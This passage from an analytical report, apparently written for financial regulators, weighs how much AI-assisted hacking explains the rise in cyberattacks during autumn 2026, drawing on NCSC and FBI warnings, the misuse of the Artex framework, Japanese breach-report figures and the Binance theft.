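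Expiry dates that are too early would encourage firms to delay, because they might hope the measure lapses before anyone checks. The regulator should therefore ask for evidence before the expiry date.

### The spring warnings and the autumn attacks

Of the warnings that can now be checked against the year's events, the prediction that software makers would have to fix far more flaws held up best. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organizations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. By the autumn, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

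The prediction about attacks took longer to assess. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said of AI's effect on hacking that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of November 3, British officials had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in flaws found.

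Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The two statements are consistent if the first was about newly discovered flaws, because the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses used in these attacks were new. The attackers ran "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI agent carry out much of a break-in by itself, which security testers had built to check their clients' defenses. The NCSC found that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. It also found the attacks noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

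The best-known of these frameworks, Artex, was free to download. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that criminals were misusing it within weeks of its July release and that it disappeared from the software site GitHub on October 8. A count up to late November found 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet, of which 7,596 first appeared after October 8. Some belonged to researchers, but the count still suggests that withdrawing a tool people can already copy does little to stop its use. The government could switch off Fable 5 in June only because the model ran on Anthropic's servers.

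On December 5 the FBI (the US federal police) published a second warning about such tools, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. The warning dates the campaigns to at least October and lists several infrastructure sectors among the targets, as well as government and police. The FBI gave no count of incidents and named no victims, and people still chose the targets. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that CISA said that week it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. Skinner adds that officials attributed most US technology outages that autumn to technical faults, so frequent outages don't necessarily mean there were attacks.

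### How much of the rise was due to AI

Reports of unauthorized access have risen sharply in Japan, where companies must notify the Personal Information Protection Commission of a breach within three to five days. The commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June, but 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 to 52. The total since April, 2,094, had already passed the previous fiscal year's 1,256.

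These figures are weak evidence about AI. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve it. The figures also count reports rather than attacks, and one attack on a shared supplier can produce many reports. In November, a single attack on Plaid, which runs an online service for businesses, affected about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If, to use an invented example, 600 of October's 830 reports came from customers of four suppliers, each attacked once, there would have been 234 separate attacks. Compared with about 162 in 16 days at September's pace, that would be a 44 percent rise instead of a fivefold one.

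AI tools that search many websites at once probably explain a good part of the jump, and the timing matches what the British and American agencies saw. The PHP flaws can't account for it because they became public only after the count ended on October 16, and slow growth in reporting wouldn't produce such a sudden change. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so a bank supervisor can learn from them mainly how exposed shared suppliers are.

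The largest loss of the autumn had less to do with AI. On October 29, thieves took $6.3 billion in digital currency within minutes from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, according to *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (Condon, 2026). Binance had reserves to cover 90 percent of the missing assets and promised to repay customers in full. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. The FBI had blamed the same group for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025, more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

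Binance traced the attack to June. The thieves got into two engineers' computers with a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement, then used a third engineer's computer to take the money. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, who runs a security company, as saying that the only new element was the attackers' use of one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach two more engineers' machines. Segal said of the other steps that "none of it required a model".

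Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, blamed AI more broadly. He told the Oxford Union that the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day as AI helps attackers (Ingham (2026), in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Segal and Zhao both have an interest in the explanation, since Segal's company sells a tool that looks for suspicious activity in video calls and Zhao founded the exchange that lost the money. Segal's account is easier to check because it matches the steps in Binance's report. A financial regulator who spent the year only on AI-written exploits would have missed this theft, which was the most expensive attack.

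AI therefore seems to explain much of the rise in routine break-ins but little of the largest theft. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals, which is roughly what happened.

Officials had tended to run together two claims that the autumn's evidence affects differently. A regulator who in April gave a 50 percent chance to "attackers will use AI to exploit known weaknesses within the year" can now treat it as close to certain, and the firms that had done the low-cost work were probably the best protected. There is much less public evidence on whether attackers will find and use unknown flaws in many firms at once. The attackers the NCSC saw relied on cheap open models or illegally resold access, and on weaknesses that should have been fixed years ago. A regulator who gave this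 second claim a 30 percent chance in April had little reason by December to move far from that estimate in either direction.
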